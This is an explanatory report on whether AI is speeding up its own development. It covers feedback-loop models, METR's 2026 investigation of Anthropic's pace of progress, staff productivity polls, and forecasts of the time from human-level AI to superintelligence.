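Davidson and his co-authors estimate a chance of acceleration of about 75 per cent if the software and chip technology loops run together, and about 90 per cent if all three loops do. They call these estimates very rough, and the estimates don't account for human obstacles such as regulation and war. The combined room for growth would be about 18 powers of ten with two loops and 23 with three.

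They find three scenarios fairly plausible. In the first, software and chip technology are both too weak to accelerate AI progress, which starts at its recent pace and speeds up only as robots build more factories. In the second, software rapidly improves about a thousandfold and then stalls, and a slow industrial expansion follows. In the third, software improves a millionfold or more within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to build chip factories so quickly that progress never noticeably slows. In the first two scenarios, AI far above the human level might arrive only after long delays.

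Buying more chips would help even if chip-making weren't automated. Davidson expects that tripling a company's chips during a software explosion would make progress two to three times as fast, because the company could train better models and run more AI researchers. He doesn't think the extra chips would keep the explosion going for much longer, since progress would still slow once *r* fell below 1.

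### When weak loops reinforce each other

Two feedback loops that are too weak to accelerate alone can accelerate together, because progress in one also speeds up the other. Suppose that making software one per cent better raises the rate of software improvement by 0.8 per cent, and that the same is true of chip technology. If either technology advanced while the other stood still, its percentage growth rate would fall, because 0.8 is below 1. But better software and better chips both make it possible to run more AI researchers, who can work on either technology. If each technology also raises the other's rate of improvement by 0.3 per cent, then making both one per cent better raises both rates by 1.1 per cent. Because 1.1 is above 1, the percentage growth rates of both technologies rise.

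More generally, two such loops accelerate together if the product of their effects on each other is greater than the product of the amounts by which each loop's effect on itself falls short of 1. Here 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which is more than 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If chip technology's effect on itself were only 0.5, the second product would be 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, and progress would slow down. The same rule applies to Burtsev's two laboratories, which cross the threshold only by learning from each other.

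*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to a whole economy. Its model is a network of research sectors in which discoveries and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. The model combines this technological loop with an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, when the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

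Automation strengthens the network by adding new connections. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plain-language account of this work in World Commerce Review, begins with an economy in which people do the labour. More output pays for more machines, which raise output further, but each additional machine adds less when the number of workers stays the same, so growth settles at a steady rate. In an automated economy, investment can also buy more AI labour, which can work in software, chip design and many other kinds of research at once.

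The authors calibrated a simple simulation to recent trends in AI progress. If AI fully automates software research and does only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, growth in the model reaches infinity within six years. The authors also find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough.

The finding that a little automation elsewhere can matter so much is more useful than the date. Growth to infinity is impossible in practice, for the reasons Ord gives, and the simulation assumes full automation of software research instead of predicting when it will happen. Such models also usually omit Trammell's limit on parallel research. In Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, however, even Trammell thinks that automating research and development would probably produce a technological explosion.

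### Revenue that buys chips

AI can also increase the supply of chips through the revenue it generates, without designing or building any. A developer that earns more money from a better model can buy more chips, train an even better model and earn more again. Cunningham and colleagues think this is obviously already happening at individual AI companies. A single company can grow very quickly this way without raising the price of chips much, even while AI has little effect on the wider economy. The loop could in principle accelerate without any improvement in algorithms.

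Their formula for economic feedback has three terms, and progress accelerates if the terms add up to more than 1. In the earlier example of their baseline model, where progress slowed down, the elasticities were 0.5 from efficiency to capability, 0.8 from capability to the rate of improvement, and 0.4 for the direct effect of existing software. Now suppose that:

- one per cent more capability raises revenue by 0.4 per cent, and the company buys chips in proportion to its revenue;
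- one per cent more training compute raises capability by 0.5 per cent, just as efficiency does;
- one per cent more computing power for experiments and AI researchers raises the rate of improvement by 0.5 per cent.

The three terms are then

research loop = 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 0.67

revenue spent on training = 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20

revenue spent on research compute = 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 0.17

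The total is slightly above 1, so with revenue included, progress speeds up instead of slowing down. If one per cent more capability raised revenue by only 0.3 per cent, the total would be 0.94 and progress would still slow down. These inputs are illustrative. To apply the formula to real companies, researchers would have to estimate five more elasticities, including how strongly revenue responds to better AI.

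Economic feedback also takes longer than a change to software, because a company has to sell its product, order chips and wait for data centres. It would probably matter little to an explosion that lasted a few months and much more to one that lasted several years. One important benefit would be computing power for experiments, which a software-only explosion lacks.

### Limits on chips, power and money

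The revenue loop works only as long as companies can turn money into computing power. Cunningham and colleagues warn that limits on electricity, capital or broader economic growth may eventually slow the growth of computing power. That would also slow software progress, which has depended partly on ever larger training runs. In one version of their simulation, Davidson and Houlden assume that computing power for AI could keep growing rapidly for about five years.

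Money to buy chips could run short. The total stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3x a year, while the cost of a given amount of computing power has fallen by a factor of only about 1.3 a year. To keep the stock growing at that pace, spending on chips has to grow about 2.5x a year. An industry that spent $100 billion in the first year would have to spend more than $10 trillion five years later, about a third of what the whole American economy now produces in a year. AI companies could not raise that much for long unless AI made the wider economy grow much faster.

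Electricity demand would grow almost as fast. Even if chips became 1.4 times as energy-efficient each year, data centres would need about 2.4 times as much power each year, or roughly 70 times as much after five years. Power plants and grid connections, like chip factories, take years to build.

The chip supply chain also depends on a few countries and companies. Software progress can continue inside one American company that already owns enough chips, but better chips require cooperation from specialists in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. If ASML designs a better chip-printing machine, it has to build the machine and a manufacturer has to install it before it can make any chips. A large industrial expansion would also need mines, construction sites and power plants, which governments can speed up or block. Davidson and colleagues think this could favour countries with a strong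 industrial base or looser rules on building, such as China and the Gulf states.

AI might shorten many of these delays. A fruit fly population, and with it the number of fly brains, can double in days, so very fast physical growth is possible. Factories might someday approach that speed, although chips, which can run arbitrary programs as a fly's brain can't, might take longer to make. But AI and robots would have to rely on today's factories and power grids until they could replace them, so the first rounds of expansion would still take months or years.

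## What measurements inside AI companies show so far

No company has fully automated AI research, so nobody can yet observe a software intelligence explosion. But AI already does part of the research at the leading companies, and if it helps much, their models should be improving faster than before. Checking this requires data that the companies mostly keep secret. In 2026 Anthropic let METR, the organisation behind the time-horizon tests, examine a large part of its data.

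### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. Anthropic gave the team benchmark scores for unreleased models, past measurements of algorithmic efficiency, and figures on training compute, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. METR did not test the unreleased models itself.

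METR measured the progress of Anthropic's models with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, their scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The estimate depends partly on unreleased models. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, lists three, which finished training in July, August to September, and September to October. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change in pace. The newer models make a lasting change in the trend more plausible.

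The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval leaves out the choice of models and the assumptions behind the index. Different assumptions about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed give results from 1.1x, which would be almost no acceleration, to 2.9x. METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

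The estimate also falls to 1.4x when METR includes models from all developers. METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

A slow start could also make the acceleration look larger than it was. Suppose Anthropic's scores rose by 12 points a year before October 2025 and by 23 points a year afterwards, which is 1.9 times as fast. If bad luck or a late start had held the company back in the earlier period, and its normal pace was 15 points a year, the later pace would be only 1.5 times the normal one. METR lists an unusually slow period from 2023 to 2025 among the reasons its estimate might be too high.

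Another reason is that the index mostly tests well-specified tasks, whose answers a computer or another AI can grade. Progress may have sped up less on work that is harder to judge, such as choosing a research direction. However, METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and that the index had sometimes understated how much more useful new models were in practice.

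Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's do not agree well either. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found no clear explanation for the difference. His best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps by itself, while the top of Epoch AI's depends more on progress in mathematics. He would watch Anthropic's more closely because coding matters more to a feedback loop. That focus on coding makes the index useful for studying AI research, but a worse guide to progress towards superintelligence in every field.

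Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic's pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, compared with its average between March 2024 and October 2025, though they said 1.3x or 3x would not surprise them. The team had not expected a large acceleration, so it was probably not looking for reasons to report one.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report of about 100 pages, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material. It added that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. One member of the team had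 received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

### What caused the acceleration

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute kept growing and improving models, but its growth did not speed up enough to explain the scores. Progress from other sources must therefore have sped up by more than overall progress did.

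Suppose that compute and software each provided half of Anthropic's progress before October 2025, which is the split Davidson and Houlden assume for AI in general. If the total rate of progress rises from 1 to 1.9 while compute's contribution stays at 0.5, software's contribution rises from 0.5 to 1.4. Software progress would then be 2.8 times as fast. It would be 1.6 times as fast with a total of 1.3, and five times as fast with a total of 3.

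Software may have improved faster for reasons other than help from AI. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. A single new method can also raise the pace for a while. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted several curves to each of four measures of AI capability and tested how well they predicted held-out data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration by April 2026, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models. People invented reasoning models, so this acceleration is little evidence that AI is speeding up its own development.

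METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025. For October 2026, it tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the pace had doubled, Anthropic would have been progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help and twice as fast with it, so AI would have multiplied the overall pace by about 1.7. With the same even split between compute and software, AI would have multiplied the pace of software progress by about 2.1, from 1.4 to 3 times the old rate.

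The 80 per cent is a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. The interviews suggest how AI could have helped. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. This would explain why AI can speed up research before it has good research taste, since a person still chooses what to test and interprets the results.

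METR found that AI could not yet make very important contributions to the central parts of model training on its own, though staff described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon. The acceleration measured so far therefore reflects researchers working with very good AI assistants.

### How Anthropic's own figures fit

Anthropic had published lower figures than METR's. According to Brinsa, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI in the public version of its August 2026 risk report, but put it below 2x. The private version gave a central estimate of just under 2x, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2x plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97x, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better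 than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

In September, Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by at least 1.5x, in the system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 5.5. Its estimate in the Haiku 5.5 card was 1.7x. METR's figure of 1.9x is higher because it also included newer, unreleased models (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). The difference between 1.7x and 1.9x therefore comes mostly from the date of the data and doesn't suggest a disagreement about method.

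Whether AI has doubled the pace of progress also depends on what one counts. By METR's central figures, the pace of progress from all causes has doubled. AI's own effect is about 1.7x for all progress, including gains from extra training compute, and about 2.1x for software alone. A company could therefore report in good faith that AI had not yet doubled its progress, while an outsider with the same data could report that AI had doubled the pace of research.

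Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research Claude does. In September it reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Work counts as led by Claude even though people supervise it, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

A 26 per cent share can't by itself explain a doubling in the pace of research. If Claude did that work instantly and the rest went at its old pace, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The rest of the speed-up would have to come from Claude helping people with the other 74 per cent. The 26 per cent may also contain more routine work than important discoveries. The share is useful mainly as a sign of how quickly AI is moving from assisting researchers to running projects, and it could rise quickly for a while without an equal rise in the pace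 of progress.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In the same post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised that the company would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks.

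### Why staff report a twelvefold gain

Anthropic's employees gave much larger numbers. In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. This was double the estimate they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

Even if the answer of 12 is correct, the company might move only twice as fast. By Amdahl's law, if 45 per cent of the research process stays at its old pace and the rest becomes 12 times as fast, the whole process becomes twice as fast. Waiting for training runs could easily make up much of the slow part. The Cobb–Douglas formula gives a similar result for a different reason. With a weight of one third on labour and no extra computing power, 12 times as much labour multiplies research effort by 2.3.

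The answer may also be correct about the amount of work but misleading about its value. Suppose a researcher used to run the three most promising experiments from a list of 36 each month and now runs all 36. That is 12 times as many experiments, but the 33 extra ones seemed less worth doing. If most of them yield nothing useful, the number of discoveries rises by much less than a factor of 12.

An average can also hide wide disagreement. If nine people vote for 3x and one votes for 93x, the average is 12x. People who enjoy using AI may be more likely to vote. Someone who has worked with AI agents for a year may also no longer have a good idea of how long a task would take without them.

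An earlier METR experiment, published in July 2025, showed how wrong such impressions can be. METR asked 16 experienced developers to complete 246 tasks on open-source software they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. They actually took 19 per cent longer when they were allowed to use AI.

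The result is out of date, because the developers used the tools of early 2025. METR's *February 2026 progress report* presents newer data. Developers from the first trial appeared to take 18 per cent less time on tasks when they used AI, and newly recruited developers 4 per cent less, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI and so withheld from the experiment the tasks on which it helped them most.

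The size of the developers' mistake in the first trial is still relevant. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, but the developers believed it had taken 80. They overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for an error of that size would reduce a reported gain of 12x to 8x, so it can't explain most of the gap between the polls and the doubling in the company's pace. The bottlenecks and the lower value of the extra work probably matter more.

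METR had raised similar doubts about Anthropic's surveys before. In its May 2026 review of the company's February risk report, METR concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because the sample was small, the questions were not detailed enough, and their framing may have influenced the answers. METR also objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could fully replace researchers, which is roughly what METR later found.

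Outsiders have guessed at lower gains in engineering. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, puts the speed-up at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.4x at the start of 2026 and 1.6x later. The figures below measure different things, which is why they seem to contradict each other.

| Speed-up | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9x (1.5x to 2.8x) | METR | Growth of Anthropic's index scores since October 2025, compared with before |
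| 1.4x | METR | The same comparison with models from all developers |
| About 2x (1.3x to 3x would not surprise METR) | METR | Overall judgement of Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks |
| 1.7x | Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | Growth of index scores, without the newest internal models |
| Just under 2x | Anthropic, private risk report of August | Effect of AI on the company's research |
| 1.6x | *My picture of the present in AI* | Research engineering, before the announcement of Claude Mythos |
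| About 12x | Staff polls in October | Each person's own productivity |

### How far the feedback is from sustaining itself

In September 2026, before METR finished its investigation, Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether AI was already helping AI research enough for self-sustaining acceleration. They found that this would require each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. They estimated that each point has raised it by about 9 per cent since coding agents arrived, based on the gains engineers reported from using AI.

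A rough calculation shows where a threshold near 15 per cent might come from. If a tenfold increase in effective compute adds 15 points to the index, one point corresponds to about 17 per cent more efficiency. If existing software neither helps nor hinders the search for better software directly, each 1 per cent gain in efficiency would have to raise research output by 1 per cent, so each point would have to raise it by about 17 per cent. The published threshold is slightly lower, as it would be if existing software helped the search a little.

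By the same calculation, a return of 9 per cent would make the feedback paths add up to about 0.65, well below the threshold of 1. If Anthropic or another company stopped adding staff and chips, the growth rate of its algorithmic efficiency would fall by about a fifth with each doubling.

The difference between 9 and 15 per cent sounds small, but it compounds. The best score on Epoch AI's index has recently risen by about 15 points a year. Over 15 points,

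required gain = 1.15^15 ≈ 8.1

estimated gain = 1.09^15 ≈ 3.6

AI would therefore have to make research about eight times as productive within such a year, but the estimate implies less than a fourfold gain. Both figures are for what researchers could achieve if new improvements stayed as easy to find as before. The actual pace of progress rises much less, because improvements get harder to find as software gets better.

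The 9 per cent estimate has the same weakness as the staff polls, because it depends on what engineers report. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 are 16 points apart, and a return of 9 per cent per point compounds to a fourfold gain in research productivity between them. If productivity had actually only doubled, the return would be 4.4 per cent per point.

Taken literally, the newer polls would point the other way. Reported productivity doubled between Claude Mythos 5 and the best internal model of October. At the threshold rate of 15 per cent per point, productivity takes about five points to double, so if the newer model scored less than five points above Mythos 5, the polls would imply that the feedback had already passed the threshold. This would be poor evidence, for the reasons above, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on whether one trusts self-reports. Cunningham and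 colleagues themselves think the return has been rising lately.

In his September 2026 essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam argued that the feedback loop would have to become five to ten times as strong. This looks like a far larger gap than the one between 9 and 15 per cent, which an increase of two thirds would close. The two estimates may start from different measures of what AI contributes today, which could explain why they differ so much.

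With a fivefold gap, the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues would imply that AI makes research only about 1.5 times as productive over a 15-point year, and with a tenfold gap only about 1.2 times. These figures are reasonable if one looks at research output as a whole and thinks that experiments and human decisions still hold it back, but too low if one accepts what engineers report about their own work. Naam also read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, which would support a low estimate.

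If AI caused most of the doubling, METR's findings make the most pessimistic end of Naam's range harder to defend for Anthropic. They do not confirm the 9 per cent figure, because METR measured the pace of progress, not research productivity at a constant level of difficulty.

A large gap could also close sooner than its size suggests. If the return per point doubled every year, a gap of two thirds would close in about nine months, and a gap of five to ten times would close in 2.3 to 3.3 years. Nobody has measured how fast the return is rising, so these times show only that the trend matters as much as the current size of the gap.

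### Why a doubled pace does not settle the question

An AI company can double its pace of progress even if its feedback loop is too weak to sustain acceleration. Suppose a company's growing staff and stock of chips triple its research effort in a year, but each further improvement takes three times as much effort because the easy ideas have run out. The two changes cancel, and progress stays steady. If AI also makes the research twice as productive that year, the pace doubles.

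Now suppose the company stops adding staff and chips. The next year, AI again doubles research productivity, but improvements again become three times as hard to find, so the pace falls by a third. AI would have had to triple productivity to keep the pace steady, and more than triple it to make the pace rise. Someone who saw only the first year could not tell whether the loop had crossed the threshold.

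Anthropic's situation resembles the first year more than the second. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but compute and staff were both still growing. A self-sustaining acceleration would continue even if neither grew.

A doubling of the pace can also be a one-time increase. METR's main estimate compares the average rate before October 2025 with the average rate afterwards, so it would still give 1.9x if AI assistance had raised the pace once and then left it constant. Under Jones's law with *r* at 0.7 and λ at 0.5, a company whose pace had just doubled would return to its old pace after fewer than five further doublings of efficiency, even if AI did all the research. Signs of a second or third increase would be more informative. METR mentions that some growth rates have recently risen again, but readers can't see which ones or by how much.

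There is better reason to think the pace will not fall back immediately. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of new algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. The finding also assumes that a company can keep buying chips, so it does not answer the objection that the need to run experiments would hold back an intelligence explosion if the stock of hardware were fixed.

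Cunningham and colleagues have listed the data that would allow a better test. They most want to know how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside AI companies, how the companies divide their research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Anthropic showed METR data on algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, attribution of progress to particular employees and spending on AI agents. With yearly figures for these, outsiders could replace some of the self-reports behind the 9 per cent with measurements. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

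## Estimates of the time from human-level AI to superintelligence

According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* called the transition slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. Most of the recent quantitative forecasts fall in the moderate band. They are hard to compare, because forecasters use different start and end points, and many of the forecasts that made news in November 2026 predict calendar dates instead of the interval.

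### Years of progress in a single year

Davidson and Houlden estimate how much AI progress would fit into one year after full research automation. They put the chance of at least three years' progress at about 60 per cent, and the chance of at least ten years' progress at about 20 per cent. For comparison, three years separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT, and another three separated ChatGPT from OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

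These estimates measure progress in years at its recent pace, counting improvements in both chips and software. They assume that software provided half of that progress and that chips no longer improve, so three years of combined progress would require six years' worth of software advances.

The odds come from running the model many times, each time with four inputs drawn at random: the initial speed-up (2 to 32), *r* (0.4 to 3.6), the gain from adding parallel labour, and the distance to the limits of software (6 to 16 years of progress). Every distance in that range was equally likely. For the other inputs, every doubling was equally likely, so an initial speed-up between 2 and 4 was as likely as one between 16 and 32.

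If software progress sped up once and then held a steady pace, the initial speed-up would have to be sixfold to fit six years of software advances into one year.

| Progress and time | Constant speed-up needed | Chance of drawing it | Chance in the full simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years in 1 year | 6x | 60 per cent | 57 per cent |
| 10 years in 1 year | 20x | 17 per cent | 18 per cent |
| 3 years in 4 months | 18x | 21 per cent | 41 per cent |
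| 10 years in 4 months | 60x | none | 12 per cent |

Over a full year, the feedback hardly changes the odds, because progress speeds up in some runs and slows down in others. It has a much larger effect on the odds of the shortest transitions. Software limits also lower the odds of ten years' progress, because in 40 per cent of the runs the limit is less than ten years' progress away.

Davidson and Houlden call the distance to the limits especially uncertain, but another input matters more for the first few years of progress. The next table shows how long three years of progress would take under their formula when one input changes and the others stay at their medians. Under their assumptions, a year of overall progress equals eight doublings of software. With every input at its median, three years of progress takes about seven months.

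| Input | Time at the unfavourable end of its range | Time at the favourable end |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 30 months | 2 months |
| *r* | Centuries | 3 months |
| Distance to the limits | 9 months | 7 months |
| Gain from parallel labour | 8 months | 6 months |

The initial speed-up and *r* therefore affect the estimated time most, and a low *r* can almost stop progress. The distance to the limits becomes decisive only if superintelligence requires much more than three years of progress.

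Davidson and Houlden don't say how much progress superintelligence requires. At their median inputs, six years' worth of progress, or a millionfold gain in effective compute, would take a little over two years. The AI Futures Project defines a superintelligent AI researcher as one that surpasses a company's best human researcher by twice as much as that person surpasses the median one. By the conversion that Davidson and Houlden borrow from Greenblatt, reaching that level requires between four and five years' worth of progress, which would take about 13 months under their formula. That is probably the most useful figure from their model, though it combines several guesses.

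They found similar odds when they allowed for retraining and for a gradual transition to full automation. They think 30 years of progress in one year is unlikely without a radically new approach to AI, because software would have to improve by about 30 powers of ten.

### From the 2023 model to AI 2027

In Davidson's earlier model, from 2023, the main part of the transition comes before human-level AI. He estimated how much effective compute would have to grow for AI to go from doing 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to doing all of them. If the required increase were 10,000-fold and effective compute grew tenfold a year, this would take four years. If automation raised that growth to thirtyfold a year, it would take 2.7 years. Davidson's central estimate for this period was about three years, and he thought superintelligence would probably follow within another year.

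With his original settings, the model put human-level AI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, which moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project. The earlier date alone is no reason to revise the forecast of what happens after human-level AI.

In the essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that automated researchers could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. If software provides half of overall progress, a decade of algorithmic progress is only five years of overall progress, so his scenario lies between the two outcomes to which Davidson and Houlden give 60 and 20 per cent.

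For AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long each step would take people without AI's help, and how many times faster AI would make the work. They guessed that people would need about 19 years to get from an AI that matches the best human researchers to a superintelligent researcher, and another 95 to get from there to superintelligence in every field. They expected AI to multiply the pace of software progress by 25 at the start of the first step, by 250 at its end, and by 2,000 once it reached superintelligence in every field.

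If the multiplier rises exponentially as the work gets done, the time for a step is

time = human years × (1/*m*₀ − 1/*m*₁) ÷ ln(*m*₁/*m*₀)

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the multipliers at its start and end. The two steps then take

19 × (1/25 − 1/250) ÷ ln(10) ≈ 0.30 years

95 × (1/250 − 1/2,000) ÷ ln(8) ≈ 0.16 years

AI would thus do a century of human research in less than six months. The forecasters' median estimate of the time from a superhuman coder, an earlier milestone, to superintelligence was about one year. Co-author Scott Alexander's summary of the scenario, *Introducing AI 2027* in Astral Codex Ten, has AI passing the human level in mid-2027 and reaching superintelligence by early 2028.

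This estimate depends mostly on the large multipliers. If experiments kept the multiplier from rising above 25, the same 114 years of human research would take more than four and a half years. Davidson and Houlden's model gives roughly a 20 per cent chance of an explosion faster than the median AI 2027 scenario.

### The AI Futures Project's later odds

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its separate forecasts with a single model that runs from today's AI to superintelligence. The model passes through several milestones:

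- An automated coder can replace a project's entire coding staff.
- A superhuman AI researcher can also match the best human researcher's taste, which makes all human researchers obsolete.
- A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- A superintelligence surpasses the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice as much as they surpass the median professional.

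The third milestone is slightly more demanding than human-level AI in the sense used here, since it requires the level of top experts.

In the simulations, the time from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence ranges from months to an indefinite period spent waiting for more computing power. With Eli Lifland's inputs, the model gave a 26 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within one year and a 43 per cent chance within three.

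Lifland's own odds were 30 and 60 per cent. He raised the three-year figure so much because the model leaves out automated chip research and factories, which could keep progress going if software stalled. He also thought that companies with plenty of AI labour could move to research that needs fewer experiments. These odds are counted from when AI can do the coding. He expected human-level AI to come later, so the time from there to superintelligence would be shorter.

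Lifland thought a fast transition was quite likely, but he did not expect one soon, since his median date for an automated coder was mid-2032 at the time. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo said he trusted the model more on when the transition would begin than on how fast it would be.

### How the dates moved in 2026

Kokotajlo's expected dates have moved later and then earlier, by several years. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives his median for AGI as 2027 in January 2025, 2028 a month later and the end of 2029 by August. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported slightly earlier dates again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, after adding AI companies' revenue and the speed-up in coding to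 their evidence.

METR's report on Anthropic caused a much larger change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast on 10 November that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work, which they call top-expert-dominating AI, would arrive before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

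Their main reason was the estimate that AI had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 per cent. The speed-up was also about five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

Lifland and colleagues then tried several ways of projecting the date of a superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
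|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth of staff's self-reported productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each index point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of their model that match a 1.7x effect in November | February 2027 |

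Requiring the model to also match a smaller effect of 1.2x in May moved the date later, because the runs that fit both figures improve more slowly.

The agreement between these methods is weaker than it looks because they rely mostly on figures from one company, some of which are its employees' impressions. The 1.7x also depends on METR's subjective guess about AI's share of the acceleration, and it would be only about 1.2x at the low end of the speed-ups METR considered plausible. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought errors were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

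Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the update went in the right direction but too far. He puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50 per cent and warns that small differences in acceleration can move the date a lot.

The November forecasts are mainly evidence about when the interval might begin, but they also give some evidence about the gap between two milestones. A forecaster who gives even odds that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028, and expects a superhuman AI researcher during 2027, must think a gap of less than a year is quite likely. The time from there to superintelligence is a separate estimate.

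### Christiano's one in three

Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave a more direct forecast that month, speaking for himself. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within one year at about one third if development does not slow. He meant AI that is much better than people at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of controlling.

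This estimate also gives a date, but it sets a lower bound on the probability of a short interval. If human-level AI had not yet arrived, reaching superintelligence within a year would mean the whole transition took less than a year. Christiano's estimate therefore implies at least a one in three chance of an interval that short, under the same condition.

He cited how well AI had begun to do research in mathematics and computer science, and evidence from METR and Anthropic that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he argued in his second Hinton Lecture that AI had fuelled more advances in mathematics during October than the previous decade had brought. He asked what would happen if the same occurred in machine learning, though he granted that the field is messier and depends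 more on computing power.

AI's results in mathematics are good evidence that it can do difficult research. They are weaker evidence about how fast AI research would go, because testing an idea in AI research often requires training a model, and checking a proof does not.

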